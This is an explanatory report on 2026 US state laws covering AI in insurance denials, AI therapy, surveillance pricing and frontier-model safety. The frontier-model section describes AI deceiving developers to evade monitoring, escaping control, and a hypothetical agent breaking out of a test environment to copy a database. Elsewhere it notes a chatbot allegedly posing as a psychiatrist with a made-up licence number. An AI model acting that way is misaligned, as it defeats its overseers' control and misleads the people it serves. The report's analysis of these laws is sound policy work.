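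Existing law also works much better when someone knows there is a problem. SB 189 helps somewhat, because rejected applicants will learn that software was involved and what data it used. But finding patterns across many applicants will still fall largely to researchers, private lawyers and the attorney general. Colorado's legislature gave his department $46,190 for the act's first budget year, assuming the work would take less than half of one employee's time.

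## How do states limit AI in health insurance, medicine and therapy?

Colorado's SB 189 leaves most insurance and medical decisions to separate laws. At least ten states passed laws in 2026 on how health insurers use AI, and most let software approve treatment but require a qualified person to make or approve a denial. States differ more on therapy. Idaho, Tennessee and Missouri only stop companies from presenting a chatbot as a therapist, while Maine and Vermont also restrict the service itself.

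No tracker lists all ten insurer laws. Manatt Health found 45 bills on the subject and counted six as enacted by late July, but left out Iowa and Washington. *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*, from Becker's (2026), includes both but not Indiana, Maryland or Minnesota. The review *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, by Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026), includes Maryland.

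### Software in coverage decisions

Many treatments need prior authorization, which means the insurer must agree that the treatment is medically necessary before it pays. The doctor sends a request with the patient's diagnosis and records. Software can compare each request with the insurer's criteria, approve clear matches and pass the rest to a nurse or doctor, sometimes with a recommendation. Insurers can also use software after treatment to "downcode" a claim, which means paying for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. Indiana and Illinois restricted that practice in 2026.

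Legislators feared that software would deny patients care without considering their circumstances. The findings in Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) warn that AI denials without real human oversight could worsen inequities and build in bias. Washington's legislature complained that patients can't always tell who made a decision or how. Senator Tina Orwall, the Washington law's sponsor, argued that only physicians should deny care because "they've taken an oath to do no harm", according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026).

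There is good evidence that insurers wrongly deny care, but much less that AI makes the problem worse. In 2022 the federal health department's inspector general examined prior authorization requests from 2019 that had been rejected by Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. That figure doesn't separate software's mistakes from people's. A US Senate subcommittee reported in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. This suggests that automation may have raised the rate, but other changes in those years could have too.

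Some of the new laws should produce better data on how insurers use AI. Maryland's HB 1563 requires insurers to report every quarter how many adverse decisions they made, for which services, and whether they used AI. Washington insurers must report the percentage of their denials that AI aided, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). To judge whether the AI is accurate, a regulator would also need to know how often patients win appeals against denials made with and without it.

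### Four insurer laws compared

| | Washington SB 5395 | Alabama SB 63 | Iowa HF 2635 | Colorado HB 1139 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | March 23 | April 17 | May 13 | June 2 |
| In force | June 11, 2026, for most provisions | October 1, 2026 | AI limit July 1, 2026; reviewer rules January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who must decide a denial | Licensed physician or health professional | Licensed physician or other competent health professional | Physician in a similar specialty, or a comparable professional if the requester is not a physician | AI cannot deny alone; a competent licensed clinician or other regulated professional must review and approve |
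| Data the AI may use | Patient's own history and circumstances, not group data alone | Patient's own history and circumstances, with no reliance on a group dataset | No specific rule | Patient's own history and circumstances, not group data alone |
| Disclosure | Reviewer's credentials to patient and doctor; AI-aided denials to the state | Use of AI in the insurer's written policies; yearly certification to the state | Signed reasons and reviewer's credentials to the doctor; nothing specific to AI | How the insurer uses AI and oversees it, to state agencies |

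Only the Iowa, Colorado and Georgia laws date from May to August. Georgia's SB 444, enacted on May 5, also requires human review before a denial.

The rule on group data matters most for unusual patients. Software might predict from thousands of similar cases that a stroke patient needs 14 days of inpatient rehabilitation. If her doctor asks for 21 because she lives alone and has a second illness, the insurer must take those circumstances into account. Alabama's wording is stricter than Washington's or Colorado's. Read literally, it is hard to obey, because developers train nearly all such software on data about groups. Alabama's legislators probably meant to stop insurers from deciding a case on averages.

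Alabama's enforcement is weak, however. Under Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026), an insurer can satisfy the main requirements with a signed attestation, and the signer may reasonably rely on the insurer's internal policies and outside vendors. The state can investigate, but it can fine an insurer only for repeat violations that amount to a general business practice. The maximum fine is $5,000, which is very little for a large insurer, though the state can also suspend the insurer's authority to do business.

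All four laws apply their human review rules to denials based on medical necessity. An insurer that refuses to pay because the policy excludes a treatment, or because paperwork is missing, may not need a clinician's approval. The laws also don't apply to many patients' coverage. A federal statute, ERISA, largely keeps states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most workers who get insurance through a job. Washington's legislators also left out Medicaid managed care plans, which serve people on low incomes, but said they intend to add them as soon as feasible.

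### Does human review work?

Washington's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) requires the reviewer to evaluate the specific clinical issues by considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Utah's SB 319 requires independent medical judgment and forbids reviewers to rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. Georgia bars AI from superseding the reviewer's judgment.

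These rules make it harder for an insurer to defend automatically approving the software's answer, but they set no minimum time for a review. A doctor could still open a file, see the recommendation and agree within seconds. ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the system checked claims after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care. A doctor had signed off on the rejections, so a law that required only a human signature would have changed little.

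Even reviewers who look carefully can defer to a machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were about 80% and 20%. Insurance reviewers do a different task and may be more skeptical of their software. But an insurer saves money when its reviewer wrongly agrees with a denial, whereas no one in the experiment gained financially from a wrong rating.

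The Iowa General Assembly's *House File 2635* (2026) has the most practical safeguards of the four. From January 2027, the reviewer must sign a statement of the specific reasons for a denial, and the insurer must attest to the reviewer's training. If the treating doctor asks, the insurer must provide a qualified reviewer to discuss the case within seven business days. A different reviewer must handle any appeal. These rules make a careless denial riskier for the insurer, though they don't guarantee a careful first review.

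Colorado instead required insurers' AI systems to keep audit logs. If the logs record how long each review took and how often reviewers overruled the software, the state could look for insurers whose reviewers almost never overrule it. That could also mean the software is good, so investigators would still need to read a sample of cases.

### Banning the claim or banning the service

If a state only bans companies from calling a chatbot a therapist, they can keep offering the same conversations under another description. A ban on the service itself prevents them from offering AI therapy unless a licensed professional provides the treatment.

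| Law | Claim to be a therapist | AI therapy as a service | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee SB 1580 | Banned | No ban | July 1, 2026 |
| Idaho S 1297 | Banned | No ban | July 1, 2027 |
| Missouri HB 2372 | Banned in advertising | No ban | August 28, 2026 |
| Colorado HB 1195 | Banned in ads and in the chatbot's own replies | Limits on licensed therapists only | August 12, 2026 |
| Maine LD 2082 | Banned in advertising | Banned unless a licensed professional provides it | July 29, 2026 |
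| Vermont H 816 | Banned in advertising | Banned unless a professional provides it or it is part of approved research | June 17, 2026 |

Some states ban presenting AI as a licensed health professional. Missouri Representative Patty Lewis argued for such a ban by pointing out that a person cannot falsely advertise as a licensed mental health professional and that "the same logic should apply to AI", KCUR (2026) reported. Tennessee and Idaho enacted their bans around the start of April. Delaware followed that month with HB 191, which bars AI from holding a license as a doctor or nurse or using those professions' titles.

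Missouri enacted a restriction on AI therapy in July, but sources disagree about which bill contains it and what it bans. Engine described SB 1019 as including a ban on AI therapy chatbots. Ungovr's *Missouri* (2026) places the provision in HB 2372 and describes it as a ban on advertising AI as capable of therapy or mental health diagnosis. Ungovr is probably correct, because Representative Tara Peters sponsored HB 2372 and also had a separate bill with the same prohibition. The provision became law either way, because Governor Mike Kehoe signed both bills on the same day, according to the Missouri Governor's Office's *Governor Kehoe Signs Healthcare Legislation into Law*. Missouri Governor's Council on Disability (2026) dates the signing to July 13.

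Colorado's HB 1195, signed on June 3, is narrower than its sponsors' descriptions suggest. Senator Kyle Mullica told colleagues that a chatbot would not be providing therapy to anyone in Colorado, States Newsroom reported. The signed act, Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026), limits therapists' use of AI in treatment and regulates what companies and their chatbots claim, including any suggestion that a chat is as confidential as a therapy session. It omits a ban in the introduced version, summarized in Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1195* (2026), on any company offering psychotherapy without a licensed or otherwise regulated professional.

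A Colorado therapist may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes. If a chatbot takes part in therapy, the therapist must be present in real time. The therapist must also review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts. The therapist needs a client's written consent before using AI to record a session, and can't turn away a client who refuses.

Maine's LD 2082, signed on April 13, restricts therapists in much the same way. According to Orrick, it also prohibits offering therapy through an online AI system unless a licensed professional provides the services. The Maine and Colorado laws resemble Illinois's 2025 therapy law, which bans anyone or anything except a licensed professional from providing therapy, according to a summary by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026).

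Vermont's ban may have a drafting problem. Vermont General Assembly's *H 0816* defines mental health services as services "provided by a mental health professional", so a company could argue that its chatbot's counseling is not a mental health service and that the ban doesn't apply. A court would probably resist that reading because it would leave the ban with almost nothing to prohibit.

States can also use older licensing laws. In May, Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI under the state's Medical Practice Act, alleging that one of the company's chatbots had posed as a psychiatrist and given a made-up license number. If the court accepts that argument, a state may not need a new AI law to stop at least some chatbots from practicing medicine.

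### Doctors' offices and hospitals

Most of the 2026 laws on AI in clinical care concern mental health. Manatt Health counted seven such clinical care laws in six states, out of 46 bills. Laws in Louisiana and Rhode Island apply beyond therapy and require health care providers to tell patients when AI records or documents a visit.

After the summer, California also acted on clinical settings. By September 30, Governor Gavin Newsom had signed what MultiState calls first-in-nation regulations for AI use in health care, though given the laws above, they cannot be the first state rules on AI in medicine overall. Another California bill, still pending in July, would have required consent before AI could record, transcribe or screen therapy patients. Manatt Health considered it the most restrictive bill of its kind.

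States have mostly not settled who pays when medical AI injures someone. In 2026 they introduced about 20 bills on liability for AI tools, and none had passed by late July. One proposal would have allowed developers to be held liable even when a clinician failed to override a bad recommendation. Without such a rule, a developer can argue that the doctor who accepted the recommendation caused the harm.

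### Do these laws cost patients access to care?

A chatbot is available at any hour and costs less than therapy, which is often hard to get. Some evidence also suggests that AI therapy can work. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues tested a purpose-built chatbot called Therabot with 210 adults. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by about half on average, much more than in the waiting-list group. If products like this keep doing well, a ban on AI therapy could deny help to people who would otherwise get none.

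Colorado Senator Judy Amabile called some AI models "bad actors claiming to offer low-cost care" and cited lawsuits over deaths, according to Colorado House Democrats. The Therabot trial does not resolve her concern, because the researchers monitored a chatbot they had designed for treatment, and most people use chatbots that are neither monitored nor designed for treatment. But her concern is a better argument for testing and supervision than for a permanent ban. Maine and Vermont make exceptions for research, so developers can still gather evidence there.

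How much access people lose depends on which kind of law a state chooses. A ban on the claim leaves the product available, and users get a more honest description of it. Colorado also exempts journaling, coaching, mood tracking and similar tools if they don't diagnose or treat disorders and clearly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care. The act separately exempts tools that the Food and Drug Administration has authorized to deliver behavioral health interventions, but that exemption also excludes anything that treats a mental health disorder. An authorized treatment for depression therefore seems not to qualify.

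Colorado's payment rule could affect access to AI therapy more than its advertising rules do. HB 1139 bars insurers and Medicaid from paying for psychotherapy that AI conducts directly with a patient. If an AI treatment proves safe and effective, people who can pay for it themselves may be able to use it, while people on Medicaid will have to wait for the legislature to change the law. Lawmakers removed broader chatbot provisions from the bill before passing it, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Colorado's Three-Front AI Healthcare Landscape Has Shifted* (2026).

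Human review of insurance denials probably has much smaller drawbacks for patients. Iowa and Colorado expressly let software assist with approvals, so a simple request can still get a fast answer. Reviewing difficult requests takes staff time, which may raise premiums slightly or slow some decisions. Washington limits the delay by requiring an answer within three days for standard electronic requests and one day for urgent ones. Reviews that use AI can also be late. In a federal pilot that uses AI to review some Medicare requests, the contractor for Washington State missed the required 72-hour turnaround.

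Iowa also removed prior authorization for recommended cancer screenings and some emergency care, so patients no longer depend on software or a reviewer to approve those services in advance. Sommers (2026) reported in *Ban on some insurance prior authorizations expected to cut red tape* that some health care providers welcomed the change as a way to cut delays.

Utah is testing whether AI can widen access to care under state supervision. Its regulatory sandbox includes a pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew routine prescriptions. In April, the state's medical licensing board demanded that the pilot be suspended immediately because nobody had consulted the board and it considered refills a task for licensed practitioners. State officials refused, noting that a physician still reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. That review makes the first phase safer, but the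 pilot can't yet show how much physician time the software would save or how safely it would work alone.

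## Which states forbid setting prices from personal data?

Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey forbid setting prices from personal data to some extent, but as of early December 2026 only Maryland's ban was in force. That ban covers groceries from large stores and delivery services, and its exemptions for discounts are so wide that a store can probably keep charging people different prices. New York's legislature passed a much broader ban in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by mid-November. Colorado's governor vetoed a similar bill, and Nebraska's died in committee.

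### Personal data, demand and shared software

The nonprofit Consumer Reports defines surveillance pricing as charging shoppers different prices for the same item at the same time because of something the seller knows about them. The seller might use browsing history, location, past purchases or a guess at the shopper's income.

Dynamic pricing usually means changing the price for everyone as demand changes, as when a taxi app raises fares after a concert. Some rival companies also take price recommendations from the same program, which lets them coordinate and can keep prices high without any data on individual customers. Landlords' rent-setting algorithms are the usual example. Colorado Governor Jared Polis vetoed a ban on those in 2025, according to Truthout's *Democratic Colorado Governor Vetoes Historic Surveillance Pricing Bill*.

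Maryland's law confusingly calls personalized pricing "dynamic pricing". The original bill did restrict demand-based pricing, by making retailers hold prices steady through each business day. Legislators removed that rule but kept the term, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Maryland Enacts Food Sector Personalized Pricing Law*.

### What Maryland's law covers

Maryland Governor Wes Moore signed the *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act* (HB 895) on April 28, 2026, and it took effect on October 1. The act covers merchants that sell food exempt from sales tax in a store of at least 15,000 square feet, and services that arrange delivery of such food. It does not cover small grocers, clothing stores, airlines or hotels.

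The covered sellers may not use personal data to set a higher price for untaxed food, whether for one shopper or a group. Personal data means information that can reasonably be linked to an identifiable consumer, whether the seller collected or bought it. The definition excludes publicly available information, so a supermarket might escape the ban if it used public property records to charge people with expensive homes more. The ban also doesn't apply to detergent or to a hot meal for immediate consumption.

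The statute then lists nine exemptions. Two are for pricing errors and system outages, and three are for differences in cost, supply or local demand. The other four protect common sales methods:

- promotions, loyalty benefits and temporary discounts, including those meant to keep existing customers
- loyalty programs that any consumer can join
- subscriptions
- prices offered to a shopper who agrees to provide personal data in exchange

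The last exemption could be very broad. A delivery app that asks new users to share their data in return for "personalized prices" could argue that every price it shows them is exempt.

A separate rule forbids sellers from using data that reveals a legally protected characteristic, such as race or religion, to deny a shopper an advantage that others receive. It applies to everything they sell. Under the statute, the nine exemptions apply only to the ban on higher food prices, so a loyalty program that withheld coupons from members of one religion would still break the law. The summary in the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) instead presents the exemptions as applying to the whole bill.

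Only the state can enforce the act. The attorney general must first give the seller 45 days to fix the violation, and a seller that fixes it faces no action. Otherwise the fine is up to $10,000 per violation, or $25,000 for a repeat. The attorney general's office expected to need a lawyer and a technologist, at about $325,000 a year, while the legislature's analysts assumed only minimal costs at first. Consumer Reports said industry-backed changes had made the law unlikely to protect Marylanders from surveillance pricing, which seems right, at least about the discounts.

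### Two shoppers and one basket

Suppose two shoppers in Baltimore use a large supermarket's app to order the same basket of untaxed groceries, and one pays $100 while the other pays $112. The table shows whether the price difference would likely be legal in Maryland, depending on the reason for it, with New Jersey's stricter law for comparison.

| Why the second shopper pays $12 more | Maryland | New Jersey, from August 2027 |
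|---|---|---|
| Delivery to his address costs $12 more | Legal | Legal, if the price changes at most once in 24 hours |
| His phone's location suggests that he lives in a rich neighborhood | Probably illegal | Illegal |
| His purchase history shows that he rarely compares prices | Illegal | Illegal |
| The regular price is $112, and the first shopper got a $12 coupon because her purchase history shows she had stopped buying | Legal | Probably illegal |
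| The first shopper belongs to a free loyalty program | Legal | Legal, if all members get the same benefits and the terms are public |
| He ordered just before a snowstorm, when the price rose for everyone | Legal | Legal |

Maryland's law is hardest to apply to prices based on location, because it exempts price differences that reflect local demand. A chain that charges everyone more at its store in a rich district can probably rely on that exemption. The case for the exemption is much weaker if two shoppers' orders are filled from the same shelf and the app charges one of them more because of his phone's location.

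The main weakness of Maryland's law is that it bans a "higher price" without defining the price it must be higher than. Suppose a store wants to charge $112 to people who don't compare prices and $100 to people who do. It can't add $12 for the first group, but it can list the basket at $112 for everyone and send $12 coupons to the second group. Each shopper pays the same either way.

If the store breaks Maryland's law, the second shopper can only complain to the attorney general. In New Jersey, he could sue for the $12 overcharge, or for $36 if the store acted willfully. Few people would go to court over $36, but New Jersey also allows class actions, so 100,000 shoppers with the same overcharge could together claim $1.2 million, or $3.6 million if the violation was willful.

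### Which bills became law

State legislatures considered more than 100 related bills in 2026, according to MultiState. These are the main ones:

| Bill | Outcome | Sellers covered | Private lawsuits | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland HB 895 | Signed April 28 | Large grocery stores and grocery delivery services | No | October 1, 2026 |
| Connecticut SB 4 and HB 5563 | Signed May 27 and about a week later | All retailers, and delivery services for food stores | No | July 1, 2027 |
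| New Jersey Fair Price Protection Act | Signed July 23 | Grocery sellers and delivery platforms | Yes | August 1, 2027 |
| New York S 8623, One Fair Price Act | Passed June 4, unsigned on November 13 | Most businesses | No | Six months after signature |
| Colorado HB 1210 | Vetoed June 2 | Companies that set prices or wages from personal data | None, because of the veto | None |
| Nebraska LB 1006 | Died April 17 | Businesses using consumer data to set prices | None, because it died | None |

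New Jersey's law is the strictest of the three enacted bans. It defines groceries to include paper products, cleaning supplies and pet food, and it allows discounts only for broadly defined groups, such as teachers, or through loyalty programs with uniform benefits (Skadden, 2026). The attorney general can seek $50,000 for each violation. The law also bars stores from installing new electronic shelf labels for one year, but they can keep and repair the ones they have.

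Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-130* (2026), retailers and delivery services may use surveillance pricing only to offer discounts. Other businesses, which seem to include hotels and ride-hailing companies, may use it to raise an online price if they display a notice such as "This price was increased using your personal data". Few companies will want to show that notice, so the requirement may discourage the practice nearly as well as a ban. The act exempts insurers and many credit decisions.

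Connecticut also counts a price as a discount only if it is verifiably lower than one the seller has advertised regularly for "a reasonably substantial period of time". This stops a store from inventing a high list price overnight, but not from raising its regular price and keeping it there. Consumer Reports warned that businesses may think they can do this and then offer personal discounts based on what each shopper seems willing to pay.

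According to Wilson Sonsini, New York already requires businesses to disclose when they use a customer's personal data to set a price, and retailers are challenging that rule under the First Amendment. The One Fair Price Act would replace disclosure with a ban for most businesses and service providers. It exempts insurers and still lets banks check a borrower's credit, BTPM (2026) reported. Legislators removed the private right of action before the vote, and the American Economic Liberties Project asked Hochul to have it restored in *NY’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Is a Step in the Right Direction* (2026). Other advocates fear that she will seek changes that weaken the bill, according to Smalley's *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (2026). Seattle adopted its own ban in October, and New York City's council approved one on November 12 by 44 votes to 5, with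 fines of up to $1,000 per violation.

Colorado's HB 1210 would also have stopped companies from using personal data to set individual wages. Representative Javier Mabrey, one of its sponsors, promised to bring it back in the next session. Nebraska's LB 1006 had a hearing in February and got no further, according to FastDemocracy's *Adopt the Protecting Consumers and Jobs from Predatory Pricing Act* (2026). A second Nebraska bill, LB 1078, would have limited the use of location data to set online prices, and BillTrack50 lists a February hearing as its last action. The state did enact LB 771 in March, but that law changes the rules for ride-hailing companies' dynamic pricing.

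ArentFox Schiff's *One Price Fits All* reported in June that California's Assembly had also passed a bill. The bill apparently did not become law, since Smalley's November article lists only Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey as states with bans.

### How common is surveillance pricing?

Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, studied the firms that retailers hire to adjust and target their prices. According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services, they found that retailers could track details as small as mouse movements and items left in an online cart, and use them to set prices for individuals. Grocery stores were among the businesses using data from these firms. This is good evidence that the tools exist, but nobody outside the companies knows how many shoppers paid more, or how much more.

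In a test published in December 2025, Consumer Reports and two partner groups had nearly 400 people shop for the same basket at the same time on the delivery app Instacart. Shoppers saw different prices for the same products from the same store, with gaps of up to 23% on some items. Consumer Reports estimated that such differences could cost a family more than $1,200 a year.

However, the price gaps came from Instacart's pricing experiments, and the published findings don't show that personal data determined who paid more. If Instacart assigned the prices at random, Maryland's law would not have prevented the gaps. Instacart soon ended the experiments, though it still lets grocers and food brands test different promotions and discounts on shoppers.

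The other evidence is weaker. In 2025 a San Francisco news outlet found lower prices for the same New York hotel rooms when it set its browser's location to Phoenix or the Midwest. Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle claims by California prosecutors that it showed customers lower prices in the parking lot than inside the store. The New York City Council cited a whistleblower who said a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. Consumer Reports found that the grocery chain Kroger builds detailed profiles of its shoppers, including one of 62 pages, but Kroger denies using personal data to set prices.

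In October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. Their answers may provide better evidence, but the states acted before getting them. That is easy to defend if a ban only stops companies from doing something they say they don't do, but harder if shoppers also lose discounts.

### Could personal prices help poorer shoppers?

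Route Fifty's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026) reported that Polis vetoed the bill over the loss of discounts, writing that "many Coloradans won't get discounts on items they buy". EPIC's *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) replied that the bill exempted a long list of discounts. In New York, the Business Council of New York State's *The No Discounts for New Yorkers Acts* (2026) accepted that companies shouldn't use personal data to charge people more than the standard price, but objected that the state's bill would also ban using the data to charge them less.

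The economic argument for personal prices is that they can let a store sell to poorer shoppers without charging richer ones more. Suppose a product costs a store $6, one shopper would pay up to $12 for it, and a poorer shopper would pay up to $8. With a single price, the store makes a profit of $6 by charging $12 and selling one, or $4 by charging $8 and selling two. So it charges $12, and the poorer shopper goes without. With personal prices, it can charge $12 and $8 and make $8. The poorer shopper gets the product, and the richer one pays the same as before.

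But suppose the richer shopper would pay only $9. The best single price is now $8, because two sales at $8 earn a total profit of $4, while one sale at $9 earns $3. Personal pricing would raise the richer shopper's price to $9 and leave the poorer shopper's at $8. Whether shoppers gain therefore depends on the product, the customers and the competition, since a shopper who can easily go elsewhere is hard to overcharge.

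The argument also assumes that poorer people are the ones who will refuse a high price. They often are, but a parent with no car and one store nearby may have to pay whatever it charges. Software that predicts what people will pay could easily charge that parent more than a wealthy customer with time to compare prices. A supporter quoted in New Jersey's signing statement similarly said that low-income shoppers are less able to adjust when prices rise.

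Under New Jersey's law, a grocer could still help poorer customers by publicly offering 10% off to everyone who receives food assistance, which would probably count as a discount for a broadly defined group. Shoppers would know about the discount and could ask for it, whereas someone who never receives a private coupon can't tell what other people paid.

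## How do state laws address catastrophic risks from the most advanced models?

California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois joined the other two in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require a yearly outside audit of these companies. None of the three laws sets a level of safety that a model must reach. All three apply only to models trained with a very large amount of computation, and most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 appear to fall below that threshold.

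### Illinois SB 315

Senator Mary Edly-Allen's bill had been stalled since April 2025 when the Senate took it up again in May 2026. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on May 21 and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It cleared the legislature on May 29. Bills on frontier models have come mostly from Democrats, but the Republican leaders of both Illinois chambers co-sponsored this one. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, the day Dougherty (2026) reported on the signing ceremony for Capitol News Illinois. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) gives the date as July 7.

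The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates' revenue. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names OpenAI and Anthropic among these developers.

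The act's main penalties apply only to large developers, and the revenue test can exclude a well-funded startup from that group. For example, a startup could raise $2 billion, train a model above the threshold and earn only $50 million a year. It would still have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but Illinois could do little if it failed to.

A catastrophic risk, under the act, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

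- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The words "single incident" exclude losses that add up across separate incidents. If criminals used a model to commit 1,000 frauds of $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold.

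From January 1, 2028, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model could be dangerous, what it does in response, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from using its models internally. The developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

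Other duties begin on January 1, 2027. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, including the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments to the report. They must also register with the state's emergency management agency, share the cost of administering the act, and send the agency summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. These summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer can propose another reasonable schedule.

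### What counts as an incident?

An Illinois developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The definition covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured as a result. It can also cover a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, even if no one is injured, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

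An AI agent could escape from a test environment, break into another company's network and copy a database, causing $5 million in damage but no injuries. The developer would have to report this only if the agent deceived the developer to defeat its controls and the incident showed that a catastrophe had become materially more likely. Companies will often be able to argue that an incident doesn't meet the second condition, and regulators may never hear about the incidents that companies decide not to report for that reason.

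The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. Individuals cannot sue under the act, but they keep their rights under other laws.

### The three laws compared

Illinois's law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The RAISE Act did not resemble SB 53 this closely until the March amendments.

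| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Computation threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
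| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same | Same |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from January 1, 2028 |
| State duties that a federal standard can satisfy | Incident reports | Incident reports | Incident reports, frameworks and audits |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

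California and New York had both earlier considered requiring audits. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but legislators removed that provision, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. New York initially passed a requirement similar to Illinois's, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

The three states' laws also matter to the rest of the country. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, Dougherty reports. A developer is also unlikely to write a separate safety framework for each state, so it will probably follow the strictest version of a shared duty nationwide.

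### Do the laws still cover the most advanced models?

Legislators used training computation as a rough measure of danger because, when they wrote these laws, models trained with more computation were generally more capable. Developers can also estimate the amount before training begins. But the measure becomes less reliable as better methods let companies build equally capable models with less computation.

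Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If his figure covered only pretraining, the first stage of training, the models might still exceed the legal threshold once later stages were added.

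Illinois counts the computing power used in the original training run together with that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) and other material changes. California's SB 53 and New York's amended definition use the same method. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the company's figure also includes the later stages. So most of the Claude models released in 2026 probably aren't "frontier models" in any of the three states.

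There is some doubt about which models exceed 10^26 operations. If a developer builds a new model by modifying an old one, the Illinois act also counts the computation used to train the old one. Anthropic may have counted differently for models that share a common base. The act doesn't say whether to count the computation a larger model uses to generate training data for a smaller one. One commenter on the LessWrong post, an outsider, guesses that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models exceed 10^26 and that several of its Opus models don't.

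Anthropic almost certainly remains covered, because training one model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. But most of the duties apply only to frontier models. Anthropic's framework need only cover those models, and the law doesn't require it to publish reports on smaller models or to report incidents that involve only smaller models. Illinois encourages reports on smaller models but doesn't require them. A rival whose models all used fewer than 10^26 operations would not be covered, however capable those models were.

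This gap will probably grow as training methods improve. If a model with a dangerous ability takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train today and better methods cut that by two-thirds, a later model with the same ability would take exactly 10^26. The law would not cover that model, because it applies only above that number.

California cannot quickly change the definitions in its law. Its Department of Technology must review them every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature, according to National Law Review. An earlier draft of the law would have let the attorney general make rules on these definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* (2025). In Illinois, the first official report with recommended updates is due in January 2029.

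California's review considers whether outsiders can verify that the law covers a model, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Outsiders have trouble verifying how much computation went into a model. Kaplan says public estimates for Claude models have usually been too high, so an outsider could easily have assumed that the laws covered models they don't.

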